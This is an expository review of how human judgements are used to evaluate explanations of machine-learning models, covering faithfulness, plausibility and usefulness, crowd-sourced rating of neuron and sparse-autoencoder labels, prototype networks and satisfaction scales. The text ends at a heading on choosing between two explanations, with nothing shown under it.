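# Human judgements of explanation quality and their stability across model settings

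## Explanations, their elements and model settings

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain to people why a model produced its output, or what some internal part of the model responds to. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can read a reason directly off those numbers, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations, such as a few highlighted words, a heat map over an X-ray or a sentence of justification. One way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask them how good it is.

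In an invented example, a classifier labels the film review "Slow at first, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me" as positive. An explanation method marks "superb", "acting" and "moved" as the reasons. The developers then retrain the classifier on the same reviews and change only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values. The retrained classifier also labels the review positive, yet the same explanation method now marks "but", "first" and "ending".

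In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) give an example of two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their last layers. Both judged a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" to be positive. Ten word pieces ranked in the top quarter for at least one classifier, but only two of them ("at" and "yarn") did so for both. For another review, the top words matched completely.

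### Three questions about a highlighted word

People will probably approve of an explanation that lists "superb", "acting" and "moved" and doubt one that lists "but", "first" and "ending". In judging explanations this way, they mix up three questions.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, in this case whether the classifier used the word "superb". A researcher can test it without anyone's opinion, for instance by deleting the word and checking whether the verdict changes. Plausibility is whether the word looks like a good reason, and it depends on who is looking. Usefulness is whether seeing the word helps someone with a task, such as a moderator who has to catch misread reviews. Rated usefulness is a person's own opinion that an explanation helped, and it can differ from the help they got. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues,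 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations raised people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility and that human judgements of quality should play no part in measuring it, because raters who understood the model well enough to check an explanation wouldn't need one. This seems right for judgement by eye. A rater who sees "but" highlighted can't tell whether the classifier relied on an irrelevant word or the explanation method picked out the wrong one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe the same confusion for heat maps over images. People can still take part in a faithfulness test if they aren't asked for their opinion of the explanation. In forward simulation, a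 person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation, and the researcher scores that prediction against what the model did.

An explanation can have some of these three properties without having all of them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The words look absurd as reasons, but the explanation was probably faithful, and it was useful because it exposed a faulty dataset that the accuracy figure had hidden.

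Jacovi and Goldberg invented an opposite case, in which unfaithful explanations help users. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an explanation that describes a model's decision boundary perfectly but tells a person to change their age or race.

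"Correct" is also ambiguous. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. So a study that asks whether an explanation is correct could mean correct about the model or correct about the subject matter, and raters who know only the subject can't judge whether it is correct about the model. Some raters don't know the subject either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that in a medical case, technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

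### Kinds of explanation and their elements

Many studies ask people to judge an explanation piece by piece. An element is a piece that a person can judge separately, and what counts as an element depends on the kind of explanation.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the output. In text the element is a highlighted word, and in a table it is a column. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which marks the parts that most affect the output. The element in an image is a region, because raters can't interpret a single pixel.

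Prototype models build the explanation into the network. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, for image recognition. The network learns a set of typical parts, called prototypes, and training ties each one to a patch of a real training image so that people can see it. Given a new image, the network divides it into a grid, compares every grid location with every prototype, and classifies the image using only the similarity scores (*This looks like what?*, 2025). Each element of the explanation is one prototype together with the patch it matched.

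A counterfactual is an input changed as little as possible so that the model gives a different output. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example "I hated the movie", the result of a small edit that turns a comment negative. The element in this kind of explanation is a single change, and a rater can judge whether it is realistic.

Some explanations describe what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Each feature responds to some pattern in the input, and the element of the explanation is a short text label describing that pattern. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, five medical experts read labels and passages and rated on a four-point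 scale whether the feature would respond. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. Half of the passages were positive cases, so the chance baseline, the score people would reach if the explanation carried no information, was about 15. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so an ordinary feature would probably do worse.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. A self-explanation is text in which the model justifies its own answer, and each stated reason is one element. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text the model writes before its answer, and each step is one element. Herrewijnen and colleagues call both self-explanations, but the order matters because a model can use a trace while working towards its answer.

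How much use it makes of a given step is hard to see from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces into steps at blank lines and had the model continue many times from each point. They then computed

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the chance of reaching the original final answer from the text so far, s, and Q is that chance once the model has also written step a. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, both announcing a check for a mistake. One of them left the chance of the final answer where it was. The other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Traces are also long. The models in this study wrote dozens of steps or more per maths problem, and with an extended thinking mode switched on they wrote hundreds or even over a thousand, which is a lot of elements to put in front of a rater.

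### Settings of the model and settings of the method

A model setting is anything that developers can vary in the model they want to explain. Examples are the random seed, the model's size, hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the training objective, the numerical precision of the weights, and any fine-tuning on further data. A setting of the explanation method changes how researchers examine the model without changing the model.

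LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, makes the difference concrete. It creates many copies of a text with random words missing, records the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z, and fits a simple weighted sum of words, g, that imitates those outputs. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text, and where no more than K words may carry any weight in g. Retraining the classifier changes f. The number of words shown, K, and the width of the neighbourhood that π defines both belong to the method. A person who sees three words may well give a different rating from a person who sees six, even though the classifier is the same.

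Explanation methods can have their own random seeds, and *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found that changing such a seed alone can change the explanation. Anyone comparing two training runs therefore has to keep the method's settings, including its seed, fixed. Otherwise they can't tell whether the highlights differ because of the training run or the explanation method.

The distinction between method settings and model settings is less clear when the explanation is itself a trained model. An SAE's sparsity, roughly how few features may be active at once, is a method setting for the language model it describes, but changing it means training a new network. In a topic model, which sorts a collection of documents by groups of words that tend to occur together, the topics are both the model and the thing people judge, so the number of topics is a model setting. Moshkovitz and colleagues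 complain that researchers rarely spell out what such choices, including LIME's neighbourhood and the SAE's sparsity, mean for the explanation. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 26.5% said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

A rating applies to one explanation of one model. Retraining can change the explanation, as Zafar and colleagues found and as *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) confirms for newer models, so a score that people gave before retraining may not hold afterwards. Stability is the degree to which ratings, or the ranking based on them, stay the same when a model setting changes. Sensitivity is the degree to which ratings change when the quality of the explanation changes. More stability isn't always better, because ratings should fall if the new explanations are worse, and ratings that never change may mean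 that the raters weren't paying close attention.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way to sort tests of explanations, using three levels that differ in who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation provides strong evidence but takes up experts' time.

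Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, do forward simulation, or say what would have to change in the input for the model to give some other output. For the review classifier, a researcher could show crowd workers the review with its three highlighted words and ask them to guess the classifier's output.

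Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for explanation quality. For text, Zafar and colleagues removed words in order of their supposed importance and recorded what share had to be removed before the classifier's prediction changed. On single sentences from film reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, that share averaged 22% with scores from the attribution method KernelSHAP and 61% with random scores.

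Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or measure in question. Researchers can easily skip that step, and Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that they now optimise measures that are mathematically precise but have no known link to anyone's work. They want human studies to record whether people perform better at a task, not just whether they find an explanation plausible or satisfying. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation system illustrates the risk of relying on performance alone, since its users perform better but learn nothing true about the model. A researcher who wants to claim that an explanation is both useful and faithful needs a separate test for each.

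### How often researchers ask people

Most papers on explainable AI report no human study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The researchers spent three months with a professional librarian building a search of titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research literature. The search included preprints but left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. A narrower search kept the 253 papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic and found a human study of some form in 128 of the other 237.

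The true share is almost certainly higher. The search phrases don't include "user study", a very common name for such work, so a paper that used only that name in its abstract counted as having no human study. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. Other counts are higher than that. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of 25. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier review that put the share at about 20%.

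The gap is partly due to what each group counted. The Scopus search included all kinds of papers, some of which use explanations to make a scientific discovery and had little reason to recruit raters. A fair estimate for the leading conferences seems to be between one in ten and one in five. The share is probably lower for the field as a whole, but nobody has measured it well.

Many of the existing human studies are weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and several others relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable. Others compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Practitioners also rely on quick checks. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% compared explanations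 with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 11.8% ran user studies.

Collecting human judgements of explanations can be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) set out to have crowd workers evaluate five methods of describing what single units in vision models respond to. It estimated that a straightforward study would cost about $108,000, and reduced the cost to $720 by redesigning the study.

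## Judging whether each element is correct

Each crowd worker in that $720 study saw 15 photographs with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle", plus advice to look the term up if it was unfamiliar. An automatic method had given the label "ground beetle" to a neuron, a single unit of a vision model, but the workers didn't have to know that or judge whether the label was a good explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, another version of *Beyond Top Activations*, later compared the workers' answers with the neuron's activations.

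Raters can help test a feature's label without seeing what the feature computes, because they only have to judge whether each input fits the label, such as whether a photograph contains a beetle. The researcher must first define "correct". For feature labels, it usually means that the label tells people which inputs make the feature respond and which don't. Some labels instead describe a feature's effect on the model's output, and they need a different test. The researcher runs inputs through the model, records the feature's activation on each, asks raters which inputs fit the label, and compares their answers with the activations. If they match, the label is faithful, even if nobody finds it plausible.

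The medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* had a slightly different task, which was to predict the feature's response. Studies of topic models also use an indirect task, word intrusion, in which raters look for a word that doesn't belong in a topic.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The result depends heavily on which inputs the raters see. Older studies mostly showed them the handful of inputs on which a neuron responded most strongly and asked whether the label described those. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that this measures recall and nothing else:

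recall = activating inputs that fit the label ÷ all activating inputs

precision = activating inputs that fit the label ÷ all inputs that fit the label

Their example uses six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to the three pets. The table lists scores for four possible labels for the neuron. The last column is the correlation between the neuron's response and the presence of what the label names.

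| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | none |

Suppose a neuron responds to images of dogs and a cat, but not to images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Raters who see only the dogs and the cat will approve the label "animal" as readily as "pet", because they don't see the animals that the neuron doesn't respond to. Precision alone is no better, since it gives "dog" and "cat" full marks even though each label misses some of the images the neuron responds to. Correlation is highest for "pet". It can't be computed for "animal", because that label applies to every image and so can't separate the images the neuron responds to from the rest.

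Some features fail to respond to inputs that fit them, even when their labels score highly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied a large SAE of the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 short texts that activated it and had that model write ten more of the same sort. They then measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call "feature sensitivity" (unrelated to the sensitivity of ratings). Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. One known cause is absorption. If an SAE has one feature for maths and another for algebra, the maths feature may stay off when a text is about algebra, because training rewards the SAE for keeping few features active.

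To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. So the features respond inconsistently even to good imitations. How common this is remains uncertain, because the 82 features are 6% of the group left after the researchers dropped almost 80% of the features they sampled. They dropped features that responded too rarely or stopped responding when the text was shortened.

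Adding some random inputs to the strongest ones doesn't fix this problem well. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They made a correct label too narrow by deleting half of its occurrences, or too broad by adding extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation computed over all inputs. Recall failed, as did scores computed on a mixture of top and random inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to pets but is labelled "animal". If 2% of the images in a collection show an animal that isn't a pet, five random images will include one of these only about 10% of the time, so the error will usually go unnoticed.

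Researchers still use such mixtures because raters have limited time. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people worked out from five examples what a feature in a vision SAE responded to, then marked 16 patches in each of ten images as low, medium or high. Five of the images were top examples and five were random. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on two features, one for tree branches and one for bodies of water.

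The medical experts' result has a related weakness. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.81 with the true activations, and their three mistakes were all misses. But having no false alarms on only 15 negative passages is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. If a feature responds to one passage in a hundred, an 18% rate would produce many times more false alarms than real cases.

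### Estimating a correlation from ninety images

The thorough approach is to measure how a neuron's activation and the label's presence vary together over the whole collection. Oikarinen and colleagues did this in their crowd study with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

ρ = average over all images of [(a − mean of a) ÷ SD of a] × [(c − mean of c) ÷ SD of c]

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, c is the probability that the image contains what the label names, and SD is the standard deviation. Running the model gives a at almost no cost, but finding c requires paying people to judge the images. The images were the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. At $0.004 per answer and three answers per photograph, checking one label for one neuron would cost $600.

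A random sample takes less work but is nearly useless for rare things. If one photograph in a thousand shows a beetle, a random sample of 90 will contain no beetles about 91% of the time, and then c is zero throughout.

The researchers instead used importance sampling, which means deliberately choosing informative cases and then correcting for that choice. The photographs that affect ρ most are those where the product in the formula is large, typically because the neuron responds strongly and there is a beetle. Since c isn't known in advance, they estimated it using SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They drew each photograph with a probability q roughly proportional to the size of the product, calculated with the estimated c. Then they multiplied each photograph's contribution by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a plain random draw. A photograph that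 was 50 times more likely to be picked therefore counts for a fiftieth as much. They also gave every photograph at least a small chance of selection, so a poor SigLIP estimate should make the result noisier without biasing it.

They checked this on neurons whose best labels were ImageNet categories, where the dataset supplies c and the true correlation is known. Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer photographs than random sampling to get equally close to the true correlation. Choosing photographs by activation alone, without SigLIP, did worse than the full method but far better than random sampling.

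### Allowing for wrong answers

Raters make mistakes too. To measure how often, Oikarinen and colleagues picked five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard" and had nine workers label each of 300 photographs. The workers' answers disagreed with ImageNet's own labels 13% of the time, although all of the workers had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a worker who correctly spots a second object counts as wrong. On the other hand, these concepts were easy, and vaguer ones would probably produce more errors.

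An error rate of 13% does little harm when half the images are positive. Suppose instead that only 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard. One rater will find about 9 of them (87% of 10) but will also mark about 129 of the 990 others (13% of 990), so only about one in 15 marked images has a lizard. Taking the majority of three raters finds 9 or 10 of the lizards but still wrongly marks about 46 other images.

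Bayes' rule does better because it takes into account how rare lizards are. Let π be the prior, the probability that an image contains a lizard before anyone has voted. Then

P(lizard | votes) = P(votes | lizard) × π ÷ [P(votes | lizard) × π + P(votes | no lizard) × (1 − π)]

With a 1% prior and three yes votes out of three, this gives

0.87³ × 0.01 ÷ (0.87³ × 0.01 + 0.13³ × 0.99) ≈ 0.75

With two yes votes and one no, it gives

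0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 ÷ (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

A majority vote accepts both images. Under Bayes' rule a yes and a no cancel out, so the second image has only one net yes, which isn't much evidence for something so rare.

In the researchers' tests, this method did only slightly better than majority voting when every image had the same 1% prior. When they replaced the 1% with SigLIP's own estimate for each photograph, the method needed about five times fewer ratings for the same accuracy. Those results combine human and machine judgement, so the version with the fixed prior better shows what people thought. The formula also assumes that raters err independently. That seems doubtful, since if one person mistakes a newt for a lizard, others are likely to do the same, and three such votes deserve less than 0.75.

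### Which labels came out best

Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of 150. In the main study, two workers judged each of 90 photographs at $0.004 per judgement, so each label cost $0.72 to evaluate. Five labelling methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two vision models produced 1,000 labels, for a total of $720. Similar accuracy with random sampling and simpler vote counting would have cost $108,000, and collecting three answers on every photograph would have cost $600,000. Oikarinen and colleagues expected each estimated correlation to be off by about 12% with SigLIP's estimates as the prior and by about 16% with the fixed prior.

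The two models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. The table gives the average correlation for each labelling method. "Fixed" means the 1% prior, so the judgement of what an image contains depends only on the workers' votes.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
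| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one concept per neuron, like the other methods. The two methods that rely on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, didn't beat the simpler ones overall, even though MAIA would need about 255 hours to label a layer that CLIP-Dissect finishes in five minutes. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the language-model methods use only the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. If this explanation is right, raters who saw only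 the top images would not have noticed that the labels were too specific.

The size of the lead is less certain. The winning version of Linear Explanations learns its labels from SigLIP, which also helped to choose the photographs and supplied one of the priors. With the fixed prior, the lead shrinks to 0.02 or 0.03, and the standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02. So it was probably the best of the five, but this study can't show by how much. All the correlations are also low because a single short label captures only a small part of what these neurons do, though noise in the votes lowers them too.

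An automatic evaluation that replaced the workers with SigLIP ranked the five methods in the same order as the workers did for ViT-B-16. For ResNet-50, it ranked Describe-and-Dissect fourth, while the workers' votes put it second. Researchers who study SAEs of language models often make a similar substitution. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language-model judge's job on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They matched the judge on 97.3% of the predictions, and scores based on their answers had a correlation of 0.74 with scores based on the judge's. The 97.3% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, since two judges who mostly answer "no" will agree most of the time anyway.

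Crowd workers also have gaps in knowledge that no formula can correct. They can look up a term like "ground beetle", but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that non-experts may favour simple labels over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggest hiring experts to judge the specialist labels.

### Prototypes and their matches

These problems arose earlier in studies of image prototypes, and were harder there because a prototype has no label. The rater has to work out what the image patch shows before judging whether it belongs. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people about two networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and needs only about a tenth as many. To avoid needing bird experts, they used ten classes of everyday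 object, such as snowmobiles.

The participants first saw a set of prototypes and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Then they judged each prototype separately and rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class. People can evidently identify a snowmobile from ten prototypes even if most of them are poor, so a good result for the whole explanation is little evidence that its elements are good. The participants also judged whether each prototype was redundant, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues couldn't interpret the answers, because "not redundant" could mean that a prototype added something new or that it was meaningless and therefore resembled nothing else.

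Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger set of studies for *HIVE*, a framework for comparing different kinds of visual explanation. The 19 studies had 950 participants in total and covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation, rated how similar each prototype was to the image region it had matched, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The photographs showed birds, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

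People were too easily convinced by the explanations. With ProtoPNet's explanations they accepted 73% of the correct predictions but also 54% of the wrong ones, and with ProtoTree's they accepted 66% and 63%. In the distinction task, on images that the model had classified correctly, they picked the right prediction 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree, where chance was 25%. Their similarity ratings had almost no relation to the models' own scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and Kim and colleagues found no significant relation for ProtoPNet. This mismatch matters a good deal because these networks are supposed to explain their predictions through visual similarity ("this looks like that").

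In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) objected that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities such as similarity, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what each point of the scale means. They also objected that HIVE departs from the model's own procedure by sorting the prototypes by class and hiding how strongly each one was activated. In addition, the rectangles it uses to mark prototypes can include parts of the bird when the real activation is in the background. Their objection that the raters didn't know the 200 bird species seems weaker, because Kim and colleagues had hidden the species names for that reason. Kim and colleagues had also deliberately simplified the explanations, leaving participants to decide only the last two steps, because a full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and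 overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with choices. Their workers saw two prototypes from different networks, each with the activated area outlined, and picked the better one. The instructions asked them to imagine someone pointing at the area and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. Workers had to get seven practice pairs right before they could start, and two pairs in every ten were hidden checks. Workers who had to pick one prototype couldn't report that both were bad, so in a second round they could also answer "Both" or "None". In that round, they judged 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 89.6% of ProtoTree's acceptable.

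Those figures are far from 27% and 20%, and the order of the two networks is reversed. Part of the gap may come from the threshold. If "fully useful" in the earlier study meant that all 15 people agreed, then prototypes that each person approves with a probability of 90% would pass only about 21% of the time (0.9^15), assuming that people judge independently. The studies also asked different questions. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked whether a prototype helped to identify a given class, and ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to any one class, so many of them had to fail. Davoodi and colleagues asked whether the patch showed an identifying part of whatever was in its own picture. A ProtoTree patch can show a bird part clearly and still give little information about the bird being classified.

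The match between prototype and image is a separate element, and every network did poorly on it. Workers compared each prototype with the region it had matched in a new image, again with "Both" and "None" as options. No network scored above 43%. ProtoPNet got 40% and ProtoTree 35%. This agrees with HIVE's finding, although the question was quite different, which makes it the most solid result in this group of studies. Davoodi and colleagues give a convincing reason. The network only needs an image to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, which doesn't require any likeness a person would recognise. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven kinds of animal with a single prototype for each, even though its matches looked very unlike each other.

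In their last test, workers guessed the model's prediction from its ten strongest prototypes. For ProtoPNet they got 96% right, compared with 54.5% in HIVE, but these workers, unlike those in HIVE, saw a class number and a confidence figure beside each prototype. They could have added up the figures without looking at the pictures. Following the model's procedure more closely made the task more realistic but a weaker test of the elements.

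More recent work relies less on asking people. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) offers 22 automatic measures, for reasons that include confirmation bias and people's trouble guessing a model's predictions.

### Labels that combine several concepts

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and some methods give it a logical label such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", in which each concept is an element. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compares three ways of producing such labels. One uses images in which people have outlined and named the objects. Another uses a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically and names them from a fixed vocabulary. The paper's own method uses a segmentation model that accepts any concept the user types in.

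La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks and excluded three who finished in under ten minutes (the median was about 30). Participants saw images with everything masked except the areas that activated a neuron, together with one label. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of the label's concepts were aligned (visible in the unmasked areas), precise (neither broader nor narrower than what was visible) or relevant (helpful for telling the model's classes apart). La Rosa and Gilpin asked for a count because a rating of degree would have needed so many worked examples that the examples might have steered the answers.

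For a model that classifies bird species, the average scores were as follows.

| Source of the labels | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The fixed-vocabulary method included "bird" in every label. All the photographs in the dataset show birds, so the word gives no information about a particular neuron. Participants nevertheless rated it about as precise as the much more specific open-vocabulary labels, even when the unmasked area was only a head or a wing. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give a low rating to a word that is true. Many of the fixed-vocabulary labels also consisted only of "bird", so participants had to choose between "none" and "all", and they tended to choose "all".

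The participants might have been stricter if they had seen "bird" next to a more specific label, but La Rosa and Gilpin showed each label alone. They had considered asking participants to rank all three labels for the same neuron, but decided this would be unfair. No human-annotated version of the bird photographs was available, so the first method had taken its labels from a different dataset, full of rooms and streets, and those labels would have looked absurd next to photographs of birds. Showing both sets of photographs would have been fairer, but the researchers thought it would be too confusing. As a result, many participants never saw a finer label for comparison, and the study could rank the methods only indirectly.

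A ranking probably wouldn't have been the best solution anyway. As in the older studies, the participants saw only areas that strongly activated the neuron, and had to judge from those that "bird" was too broad. Photographs of birds that leave the neuron inactive would have shown this directly. In this dataset, "bird" fits every image and so has no correlation with anything, like "animal" in the pets example. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that numerical measures should remain the main way to evaluate such labels, and that user studies are worth running for qualities like relevance, which are hard to put into a formula.

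## Rating usefulness and testing it

La Rosa and Gilpin's participants scored labels for relevance, so they gave an opinion of how useful the labels were without having to use them. Asking for an opinion takes much less work than testing people on a task. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists interviews, self-reports and agreement scales as ways to measure whether explanations satisfy people.

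### Satisfaction scales

An agreement scale gives people a statement and asks how strongly they agree with it, usually on five or seven points. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used one for explanations. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, and measures it with eight statements, each rated on five levels of agreement. Researchers still use all eight with small changes in wording, as in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). The table gives the gist of each statement, what an answer measures, and a task that would check the answer.

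| Statement | What the answer measures | A task that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system works | Perceived understanding | Predict the system's outputs |
| The explanation is satisfying | Liking | None |
| It has sufficient detail | Perceived sufficiency | See whether more detail improves performance |
| It seems complete | Perceived completeness | Compare it with what the model used |
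| It tells me how to use the system | Rated usefulness | Use the system |
| It is useful to my goals | Rated usefulness | Do the user's own task |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | Perceived knowledge of accuracy | Estimate the accuracy |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system | Perceived ability to spot errors | Pick out the wrong outputs |

Whether someone likes an explanation can't be checked against anything beyond their own opinion. The other statements are claims about the explanation or about what the person can do, and the person may be wrong. None of them measures faithfulness. "Complete" comes closest, but users can't see which reasons an explanation has left out.

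Hoffman and colleagues meant the scale to be used alongside other measures. They hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations help users build a better mental model (their own picture of how the system works), which then leads to better performance and well-placed trust. They recommended measuring each of these separately. Satisfaction ratings alone don't test whether explanations improve users' mental models, performance or trust.

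Their own evidence for the scale is weak. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and dropped one statement that many found confusing. They also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that answers to different statements tended to rise and fall together. This doesn't show that the statements measure satisfaction, because answers to eight questions about a person's mood could be just as consistent.

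Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was not significant at the usual threshold. Eight five-point statements can't add up to more than 40, so either the volunteers used a different version of the scale or the published average is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that it still lacks psychometric validation, which seems a fairer conclusion.

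The alternatives also have problems. The System Causability Scale has ten statements, but according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), its only validation is one small pilot study in medicine. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) presents a scale for rating individual columns of a table. Some of its statements are about whether people understand the column and how it was measured, and the rest are about whether the column seems a sensible input for the prediction. The second group grew out of a planned subscale called "Faithfulness", but whether an input seems sensible is a question of plausibility.

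### Choosing between two explanations

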